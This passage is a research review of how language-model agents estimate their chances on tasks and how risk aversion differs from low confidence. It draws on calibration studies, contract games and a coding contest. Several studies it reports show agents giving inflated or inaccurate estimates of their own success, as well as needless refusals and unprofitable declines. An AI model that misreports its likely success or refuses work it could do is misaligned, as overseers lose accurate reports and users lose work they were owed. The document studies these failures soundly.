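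The models were also weak at ranking tasks by their chance of solving them. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. Even for Opus 4.5, which scored highest, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 and so includes chance.

### Estimates during the work

An agent sees more of a task as it works, so its estimates should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects for agents to fix. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, a limit that rarely mattered. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. The researchers told it that they were testing its estimates, not its success. They ran five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting some twice because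 they ran with different reasoning settings.

The results contradicted their expectations. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better than the others at estimating their chances, and were sometimes worse.

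The Sonnet models' rankings improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which raised AUROC. It then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Several of these models ranked tasks much better again when they reflected on their submitted work. An estimate from early in the run would have been more useful than a late one for deciding whether to continue.

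Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. They asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run, and again when the patch was finished.

| Average estimate (AUROC in brackets) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
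| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the attempt | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 the drop was a poor predictor of which runs would fail. Opus 4.5's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. Only Gemini 3 Pro got better at ranking its runs by their chance of success as they progressed.

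The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain their conflicting results. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for an estimate within its own conversation. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the run so far, with a prompt that mentioned possible signs of confusion. The experiments also used different models and tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action after committing to it, which fits the Sonnet results. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is uncertain.

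The form of the question can greatly affect a model's estimate. Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success rose from 17% with a quarter of the run left to 61% for the finished patch. Finished patches often looked plausible. In one example, an evaluator that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Asking evaluators to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence in all three models but did not eliminate it.

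Even a good AUROC during a run can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that confidence may be higher in successful runs because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. In recorded runs of the small model Qwen2.5-7B in three simulated environments, the untrained model's stated confidence predicted success about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. An agent could therefore seem able to judge its own work when it had only noticed that successful runs tend to be short.

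Hathidara then trained the model to predict the outcome of its runs. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more difficulty telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones at the same task. An agent can skip a task if it knows the task is hard, but to decide whether to abandon an attempt and retry, it has to judge whether that attempt is going worse than a fresh one would.

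### Evidence from choices and activations

A model's stated chance of success may not reflect all the information it could use to choose tasks, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' choices instead. In the "Delegate Game", a model tries to maximise the team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model answered correctly on its own. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

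Many models tended to answer the questions they could get right alone, and newer models generally did this better, but the effect was small. Ackerman measured the correlation between answering correctly alone and choosing to answer in the game, controlling for visible features such as the question's length, topic and difficulty rating. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, it never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose well enough for the team to outscore its better member working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

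Some models used the information they had badly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Others were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. In a second game, Ackerman told models that an earlier answer, which they couldn't see, was wrong. To respond well, a model had to predict the answer it would normally give and choose another. Some could do this, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

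Ackerman's measure is stricter than necessary for allocating a budget. It excludes successful predictions that a model bases on how hard a question looks. An agent choosing among issues can still use such signs, and it doesn't matter whether its estimate comes from introspection or from the wording of the issue. But the signs can mislead, because the tasks that are hard for a model may differ from those its training text suggests are hard, as with the numerical questions.

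Models' internal activity also contains information about their chances. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of six open models just after they had read a question and before they began to answer. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, then drew a line between the two averages. They used a new question's position along this line to predict whether the model would answer it correctly.

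This simple method usually ranked questions better than the model's stated confidence. For Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on trivia was 0.83, compared with 0.58 for stated confidence. On matching cities to countries, it was 0.88, compared with 0.69. So the model's activations contained information about its likely success that its stated percentages didn't reflect.

Some of the information in the activations is about the question more than the model. For five of the six models, a separate classifier that saw only the question's text predicted success on new trivia questions better than the activations did. On most other subjects, the activations did better, which suggests that they also reflect the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that, of two equally capable models trained on different text, each was slightly better at predicting its own performance than the other's.

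Neither kind of signal is reliable on unfamiliar work. Predictions based on activations from trivia questions were close to chance on mathematical word problems, with AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. Activations from the word problems themselves gave better predictions, so the method had failed to transfer to a new kind of task. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy and found a possible reason. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistent the model's answers were. An agent with the same fault would be most likely to overestimate its chances on an unfamiliar project where it repeatedly makes the same mistake.

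### Results from newer models

*Uncertainty Decomposition*, from June 2026, also reports that agents' confidence scores helped to rank tasks. But the scores exceeded the agents' success rate under all three methods tested, so they needed correction before they could be used as probabilities.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and unsolved mathematical conjectures. The model chose 100 conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each. Its estimates were useful for ranking the conjectures but "badly wrong as literal success probabilities". The researchers kept only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more, and later had to drop 13 of them. Because of the 50% cutoff, the study can't show whether the model would have been right to skip the conjectures it rated lower, which an agent with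 a limited budget also needs to judge.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents' predictions of their own scores on long, specialised tasks were also too high on average. Giving the agents more information improved their calibration. But they could still underrate their own ability relative to a tool, as they rarely rejected a specialist model that was worse than they were. On a set of astronomy questions, they seldom answered with their own underlying model, although it would have done better.

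The newest evidence suggests that some models underrate themselves more generally. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which models estimated their own scores on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Their estimates barely changed after the models used web access and coding tools to test their abilities. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from text about older models than from its own experience in training.

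A model with a low estimate of its general capability may still have a high estimate of its chance on individual tasks. For example, it might believe it is about as capable as last year's systems and still expect to fix almost any bug it reads about. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that the successors of 2025 models will also be overconfident.

### When the ranking is enough

Suppose an agent faces nine equally valuable tasks. Its true chance of success is 70% on three of them, 40% on another three and 10% on the rest. The table compares four sets of self-estimates under two rules. Under the first rule, the agent can attempt three tasks once each and loses nothing by failing. Under the second, it can attempt each of the nine tasks once, but a failure loses as much as a success gains.

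| Self-estimates for the three groups | Expected successes with three attempts and no penalty | Expected points with nine attempts and a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 40%, 10% (accurate) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 95%, 70%, 40% (too high) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 45%, 20%, 5% (too low) | 2.1 | 0 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% (right on average, but no ranking) | 1.2 | 0 |

With three attempts and no penalty, only the ranking matters, so the overconfident and underconfident agents choose the same three tasks as the accurate one. The last agent is perfectly calibrated over the nine tasks as a whole, but it has to choose at random.

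With the penalty, the agent should attempt only tasks with more than a 50% chance of success. The overconfident agent attempts six tasks and earns half of what it could have. The underconfident agent attempts none, even though it ranks the tasks perfectly. The same errors occur without a penalty if unspent money has another use. For example, at the earlier price of 0.1 solved issues per dollar, the overconfident agent would spend $15 on the three 40% tasks and solve 1.2 of them on average, when the same $15 could be expected to solve 1.5 issues elsewhere.

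The weak rankings in recent experiments would help an agent choose tasks, but only modestly. Opus 4.5, for example, had an AUROC of 0.64 and a success rate of 27%. If it could attempt only 50 of 100 tasks, and its estimates for solved and unsolved tasks followed bell curves of equal width, it would solve about 17 tasks by choosing those with the highest estimates. It would solve 13.5 on average by choosing at random, and 27 with a perfect ranking. Subtracting 37 percentage points from every estimate would remove its average overconfidence without changing any of these results.

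This holds only if the inflation preserves the differences between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another.

Inflated estimates can also make an agent rank tasks in the wrong order if the tasks have different costs. For example, a $2 issue with a 20% chance of success yields 0.10 expected solutions per dollar, while a $5 issue with a 60% chance yields 0.12. If the agent adds 30 percentage points to both estimates, the $2 issue appears better, at 0.25 against 0.18. Adding the same number of points to every estimate favours cheap tasks, but multiplying every estimate by the same factor would leave the order unchanged.

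To plan retries in advance, an agent also needs accurate estimates of its chances, not just the correct order of tasks. In the earlier example with ten attempts and five tasks, the true chances were 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 2%. Suppose the agent halves its chance of failure on each, so that its estimates are 95%, 80%, 65%, 55% and 51%. The order is still correct, but the best split based on these estimates gives three attempts to the 2% task and only two to the 30% task. The agent can then expect to solve 2.50 tasks, compared with 2.79 for the true best split and 2.57 for an even one. If the agent learns each result immediately and its chances stay the same after a failure, the correct order is enough again, because it only has to attempt the most promising unsolved task each time.

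An agent that can stop partway through an attempt has to weigh its estimated chance of success against the value of the remaining budget. Suppose it abandons any run that it rates below 50%. Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17% at the three-quarter mark, so this rule would end about two thirds of the runs or more. It would do little to spare the successful runs, because their estimates were almost the same as those of the failed ones. A lower threshold would let more runs continue, but it would not help the agent pick the ones that would succeed.

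The overall level of a model's confidence is often easier to correct than its ranking of which attempts are more likely to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in its finished patches with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual results. The average gap between confidence and success rate, measured within bands of similar confidence, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. It also needs results from similar tasks, which an agent starting on an unfamiliar project may not have.

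## Telling risk aversion from low confidence

An agent may decline a task because it doubts its ability to solve it. It may also expect to succeed but decline because it is averse to risk, misunderstands the rules, or has a better use for its budget. The remedy depends on the cause, because improving an agent's calibration won't help if its estimates are already right. But the causes are hard to tell apart, since each can lead to the same refusal.

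### Four reasons to decline the same contract

Suppose a contract pays an agent $1 if it solves a coding task and charges it $1 if it fails. Four agents each have a real chance of success of 65%, so accepting would earn them 30 cents on average, but all four decline.

| Reason for declining | Chance of success the agent believes it has | Chance it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 45% | 50% |
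| Risk aversion | 65% | 70% |
| Misread rules (it thinks a failure costs $2) | 65% | 67% |
| High price (the same tokens would earn 40 cents on another task) | 65% | 70% |

The first agent is wrong about its own ability, and the third is wrong about the rules. The second has the facts right but wants better odds before it will gamble. The fourth is right to refuse, because accepting would cost it 10 cents on balance. Someone who saw only the four refusals could not tell which agent was which. The agents' self-estimates, if honest, would identify the first agent but would not distinguish the other three from one another.

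### Risk aversion as a curved utility function

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, *u*(*w*), which assigns a number to each amount of wealth *w*. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility. If the function is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. If the function flattens as wealth grows, losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining one raises it, so the agent is risk-averse.

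Suppose an agent can either fix one issue for certain or take a gamble that fixes two issues or none, and its utility is the square root of the number fixed. Fixing one issue has a utility of 1, and fixing two has a utility of 1.41. The agent gambles only if the chance of success is above 1/1.41, or 71%, although a 50% chance would fix the same number of issues on average. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, would not change the agent's choices, because its risk aversion depends only on how the utility curve bends.

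This definition is easy to misapply if the agent's real goal differs from the score an observer has in mind. Suppose a contestant has 5 points, a rival has finished with 6, and only a win counts. With one attempt left, the contestant can try a one-point task with a 90% chance of success or a two-point task with a 30% chance. The one-point task is worth more points on average (0.9 against 0.6), but it can't produce a win, so the contestant should try the two-point task. A contestant who was ahead might sensibly refuse a gamble that would raise its average score. An observer who considered only points would call the first contestant risk-seeking and the second risk-averse, even though both are maximising their chance of winning.

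On a test that counts solved tasks, if the tasks are independent, cost the same and carry no penalty for failure, an agent should attempt the ones it is most likely to solve, however risk-averse it is. Picking the easiest tasks on such a test is therefore not evidence of risk aversion. Risk aversion matters when the options differ in how widely their outcomes vary. For example, $10 might buy one certain fix, or two $5 attempts that each have a 60% chance of success. A risk-averse agent may prefer the certain fix, although the two attempts would fix 1.2 issues on average.

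Risk aversion can't explain why an agent declines its last attempt if failure carries no penalty and leftover budget has no value. Trying might raise the agent's score and can't lower it, however risk-averse the agent is. An agent that still declines must estimate its chance of success as zero, misunderstand the rules, or have a goal the score leaves out, such as not handing in poor work.

### Nine contracts in a row

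In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported an experiment that recorded both self-estimates and choices. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result, which stayed in the conversation along with its running profit. If it declined, it was not told whether it would have succeeded.

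The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They replaced some tasks for the later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable, and a model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Accepting one contract did not use up the chance to accept another, so a need to save budget can't explain the refusals.

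Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline offers, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, the same rate as a perfect forecaster. But its estimates of its chances of success fell only a little and remained far too high, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at almost the same rate. Its AUROC improved slightly, but its estimates barely changed and its profit stayed near zero.

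GPT-4.5 and the rest of the Claude Sonnet family also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so greater capability did not guarantee this kind of learning.

Models can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even without getting better at telling solvable ones from unsolvable ones, because they could already rank contracts to some extent. In this experiment, average profit per offer, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts 90% of both earns nothing. If it raises its standard and accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer. Declining at random would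 lower both shares equally and still earn nothing. Sonnet 3.5 could probably rank contracts usefully from the start but set its standard too low to profit.

Real tasks may be harder to sort, because the researchers left out every task that only some of the models could solve. The outcomes of those tasks are likely the hardest to predict.

### Inferring utility from acceptance thresholds

Sonnet 3.5's acceptances fell much more than its estimates did, which Barkan and colleagues took as a sign of high risk aversion. In an appendix, they worked out a utility function for each model from its choices.

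They grouped the offers by the model's profit at the time, *w*. Within each group, they found the threshold *t*, the stated chance of success that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions.

A model whose estimate is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Accepting raises its profit by $1 with probability *t* and lowers it by $1 with probability 1 − *t*, so the expected gain and the expected loss in utility must balance:

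*t* × (*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)) = (1 − *t*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)).

Because the scale of utility is arbitrary, the researchers could set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. Suppose a model with zero profit has a threshold of 0.7. The equation becomes 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × (0 − *u*(−1)), which gives *u*(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.33. Losing the first dollar therefore matters about 2.33 times as much as gaining one.

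The rest of the curve can be calculated one dollar at a time. If the threshold is also 0.7 at a profit of $1, then 0.7 × (*u*(2) − 1) = 0.3 × 1, so *u*(2) is about 1.43 and the second dollar adds only about 0.43. If the threshold is 0.7 at a loss of $1 as well, *u*(−2) is about −7.78. A risk-neutral model would have a threshold of 0.5 at every balance, and its utility curve would be a straight line.

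Barkan and colleagues used the Arrow-Pratt index, −*u*″(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), to measure how sharply each curve bends. The index is the rate at which the slope falls, divided by the slope. In the example, approximating both derivatives from neighbouring points gives an index of 0.8 at zero profit.

Every model's utility rose with profit, as it should for an agent trying to make money, and every model was risk-averse at every level of profit. For most models, risk aversion was fairly constant down to a loss of $2 and lower at larger losses. Psychologists have found a stronger version of this pattern in people, who often take more risks when they are losing. The researchers concluded that the models chose roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, and did badly because those estimates were too high.

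### Whether stated chances are real beliefs

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the model acts on the chance it states. Suppose a model says 70% but chooses as if the chance were only 50%. If it is risk-neutral, it will accept contracts that it rates above 70% and decline the rest. The calculation will then give *u*(−1) = −2.33, and the model will wrongly appear risk-averse.

Discounting of this kind would be a sensible response to the experiment. After seeing half of its confident submissions fail, a model might learn that it succeeds only about half the time on tasks it rates at 80%. It would then accept fewer tasks while its stated probabilities hardly changed, as Sonnet 3.5 did.

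The existing data could help test this. Barkan and colleagues grouped offers by profit but not by position, so a model that had broken even after two contracts was grouped with one that had broken even after eight. A model with a fixed attitude to risk should have the same threshold in both cases. If the threshold rises with experience at the same profit, the model is probably learning to discount its estimates.

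The instructions are another possible cause. The researchers told the models to maximise profit, but also warned that some contracts were very challenging and told them to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model might reasonably decide that a 60% chance of success isn't enough to be confident. They also said that a past failure was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious. A threshold above 50% could come from following this advice, and a risk-neutral model that took the warnings seriously would have a reason to discount its estimates of success.

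Barkan and colleagues acknowledged that a stated chance might differ from the "true confidence" behind a decision. They replied that stated chances strongly predicted the models' decisions, and that the decisions were approximately rational if those chances were taken at face value. But a model that privately discounts its estimates can still rank tasks in the same order, so a threshold on its stated chances would predict its decisions just as well. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to match that estimate.

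Later evidence weakens the reply further. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence without telling them that they could abstain. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Models abstained more under a cautious prompt than a neutral one, but the pattern was similar under both.

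For four models that answered without extended reasoning, Kumaran also compared stated confidence with the probability the network had assigned to its chosen answer. The part of one stated-confidence measure that didn't overlap with this probability still helped predict abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence may therefore partly express a readiness to commit to an answer. If so, the number that Barkan and colleagues treated as a belief already includes some of the preference they wanted to infer. However, Kumaran's models were rating finished answers, so the result may not apply to forecasts made before an attempt.

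### Changing the penalty

If refusals come from a stable attitude to risk, they should change predictably when the payoffs change. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four-option questions on medicine, science and general knowledge. Each model was told how many points it would gain for a correct answer and lose for a wrong one, and that refusing scored zero.

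A model needed an 89% chance of being right to justify answering when a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight. It should always have answered when a correct answer earned four points and a wrong one lost one, because even a random guess gained a quarter of a point on average.

The models sometimes answered when they should have refused, and sometimes did the reverse. In one condition, a correct answer earned no points and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. On hard science questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 still answered 58% of the time, GPT-4o 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 94%. In the conditions where guessing raised the expected score, the models refused 1% to 6% of the questions. They refused a few even when wrong answers lost no points.

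In the extreme cases, the models failed to apply the rules they had been given. They submitted answers that couldn't earn points and refused to guess when a wrong answer carried no penalty. Neither low confidence nor risk aversion can explain these choices, because the first could gain nothing at any level of confidence and the second avoided no risk.

To test whether the models could apply the rules when the odds were known, the researchers replaced the questions with a game. One of four boxes held a prize, and the model could open a box or walk away, with the same payoffs as before. The models now walked away at least 93% of the time when the gamble was bad and at most 8% of the time when it was good. In a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 sampled responses to the box game and 100 to the science questions. They found expected-value calculations in 95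 of the box-game responses but only 4 of the science responses. In one response to a science question, with one point to gain and eight to lose, the model gave its confidence as 95% but declined to answer because the possible loss was so large. At that confidence, answering would have gained 0.55 points on average.

The game is also indirect evidence about Sonnet 3.5, because Barkan and colleagues used the same version of the model. Sonnet opened a box 98% of the time when it had a 25% chance of gaining four points and would otherwise lose one. An agent with the utility curve from the worked example, extended at a constant 0.7 threshold, would have opened the box only if its chance of winning was at least 58%. The game used points rather than dollars, and Sonnet's own thresholds may have been lower than 0.7. Still, Sonnet's caution over contracts looks more like discounting its estimates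 or following the prompt than a general dislike of gambles.

Wu and colleagues then split the decision into three requests. The model first answered the question, then stated its confidence in the answer, and finally saw the payoffs and decided whether to submit. The table gives the average scores of six 2024 models with a penalty of eight points for each wrong answer. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0.

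| Questions | Payoffs and question in one request | Three separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.36 | 0.01 |

Using a separate request for each of the three steps helped a great deal, but on the science and medical questions the models would still have done better by refusing everything. Listing the steps in a single request gave no consistent benefit. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved with separate requests. But when the penalty for wrong answers was small, the separate decision step slightly lowered scores because it led to needless refusals. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in those cases.

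Newer models also hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models' stated confidence and willingness to answer hardly changed as the penalty rose, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

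The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Much of the loss therefore came from the model's decision rule, and the rest came from stated confidence that was too high.

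These models acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues inferred. The settings differ, because one involves abstaining after writing an answer and the other involves turning down work. Models may also have a trained habit of always answering. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at $1 throughout, so their thresholds can't show whether the models would have responded to a larger loss.

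### Consistent attitudes across tasks

A model might still have a characteristic level of caution, even if it responds badly to penalties. Sun, Min and colleagues looked for one in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), using three simulated jobs: flying a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money among investments. Six models and 100 people rated the danger of the situation in each trial from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

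For each model and job, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted the decision category from the danger rating. They used the curve's average height, between 1 and 5, to measure risk attitude, and its slope to measure how strongly decisions responded to perceived danger. Each model completed 100 varied trials per job, and 90 more that repeated three fixed situations to check its consistency.

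Given similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same category 99.7% of the time on average, while Grok 4, the least consistent model, did so 80.3% of the time. The models' order from cautious to aggressive was also stable, with one exception.

| Model | Rank with patients and with investments (the same in both) | Rank with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
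| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |

(1 is the most cautious and 6 the most aggressive.)

Without Grok 4, the other five models ranked in the same order in all three jobs, which would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.017). But the researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing that it didn't fit. With all six models, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the other two (0.33), and with so few models that could easily be chance. The slopes were less stable across jobs than the average heights. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, although six models would probably vary less than 100 people anyway.

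The study is good evidence that some models differ consistently in how they turn a stated level of danger into a decision, but weaker evidence about risk aversion. A danger rating has the same problem as a stated chance of success. If one model habitually gives higher ratings than another, it will seem bolder at any given rating, even if their underlying estimates of the danger and their choices are the same. That habit could persist across jobs and produce the stable order.

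Cautious choices could also be correct for a risk-neutral agent. In the patient task, underestimating an emergency carried a larger penalty than overestimating one, so such an agent should lean towards urgent care. None of the tasks required a model to choose which ones to attempt, so the ranking may not predict how these models would spend a limited budget.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

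The most direct approach is to change one cause at a time. Each of these changes would lead only one of the four agents that refused the $1 contract to accept it.

| Change, with everything else the same | Agent that now accepts |
|---|---|
| A lottery with a known 65% chance replaces the coding task | The one with low confidence |
| The gain and the loss both fall from $1 to 10 cents | The risk-averse one |
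| The experimenter corrects any mistake about the rules | The one that misread them |
| Leftover tokens become worthless | The one with a better use for them |

Smaller stakes help because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small range of wealth. If, at every level of wealth, an agent requires a 70% chance of winning before it risks $1 to gain $1, its utility curve implies a threshold of about 52% for 10 cents and more than 99.9% for $10. A risk-neutral agent that discounts its estimates would have the same threshold at all three stakes. So would an agent that counts every loss 2.33 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. An experimenter could identify the last agent by offering choices without losses, such as one between a sure $1 and a known chance of $2.

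A different test measures belief without relying on stated numbers. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between the contract and a lottery with the same outcomes, gaining $1 or losing $1, and varies the lottery's known odds. Any agent that prefers gaining a dollar to losing one should choose whichever option it thinks is more likely to pay, however risk-averse it is. If a model says its chance of success is 70% but prefers a lottery with a 55% chance, it is probably discounting its estimate. If it switches to the lottery only when the lottery's chance of winning passes 70%, the estimate is probably the belief it acts on, and something other than low confidence must explain why it declined the contract. The test could still mislead if the model likes or dislikes coding.

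With access to a model's internals, researchers can also try to change its confidence directly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this in Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence while the model decided whether to answer a question. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. They attributed most of this effect to changes in confidence and less of it to changes in the rule for acting on confidence. In a separate stage, they told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models adjusted their behaviour when the threshold changed.

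This did not fully separate risk aversion from low confidence, because the researchers built the pattern by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak. The pattern may therefore include some willingness to answer as well as confidence in the answer. A cleaner test would derive the pattern from trials where the model could not abstain, then check whether it also changed the model's choices in lotteries with known odds. If the pattern carried only confidence in the answer, it should not change those choices.

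## A cautious and an aggressive agent in the same programming contest

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that entered the same programming contests with the same budget. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried many problems, submitted many wrong answers and usually won. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for software work, tried few problems, was often right when it submitted, and usually came second. The researchers called the first strategy aggressive and the second risk-averse. Their figures support this difference in behaviour, but are much weaker evidence that either model has a fixed attitude to risk.

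### The rules

The researchers ran the contests in USACOArena, an environment they built from USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) problems. The format follows that of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams. Each contest has twelve problems, three from each of four divisions. A Bronze problem is worth 1 point, a Silver 2, a Gold 5 and a Platinum 10, so a perfect score is 54. A solution earns points only if it passes every hidden test.

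Each agent in USACOArena starts with 20 million credits and spends most of them on tokens, at rates based on the model provider's prices. Testing code costs 10 credits, and a hint costs 500 to 1,500. The contest can also charge for elapsed time, but the researchers set this charge to zero when comparing models because network delays would have made it unfair. At each turn, the model receives its score, its remaining credits and the current rankings. It then chooses whether to read a problem, buy a hint, test code, submit a solution or leave the contest.

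A rejected submission brings a penalty of 100 credits, but this doesn't lower the agent's score or bring it closer to its credit limit. The penalty matters only in a tie, which goes to the agent with the lower total of credits spent and penalties. Even then, 200 rejected submissions add only 0.1% of the budget to that total. Unspent credits also matter only in a tie. To win, an agent should therefore keep working on its most promising unsolved problem until its credits run out.

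### The results

Zhou and colleagues ran each of the four contests of the 2024–25 season five times. A model had to solve an easy Bronze problem to qualify. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Average rank | Average score | Credits used (millions) | Rejected submissions per contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 41 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 1.70 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 3 |
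| Qwen3-235B | 4.00 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 36 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.35 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.00 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 14 |

(The last column is the average penalty divided by 100.)

Gemini came first in 14 of the 20 runs and GPT-5-Codex in the other six. Gemini had 41 submissions rejected per contest, so its precision (the share of its submissions that passed) must have been roughly 7% to 15%, depending on which problems earned its 14 points. In three other runs, all on one contest, the researchers measured a precision of 68% for GPT-5-Codex. It attempted 16 problems across those runs, about five of the twelve each time.

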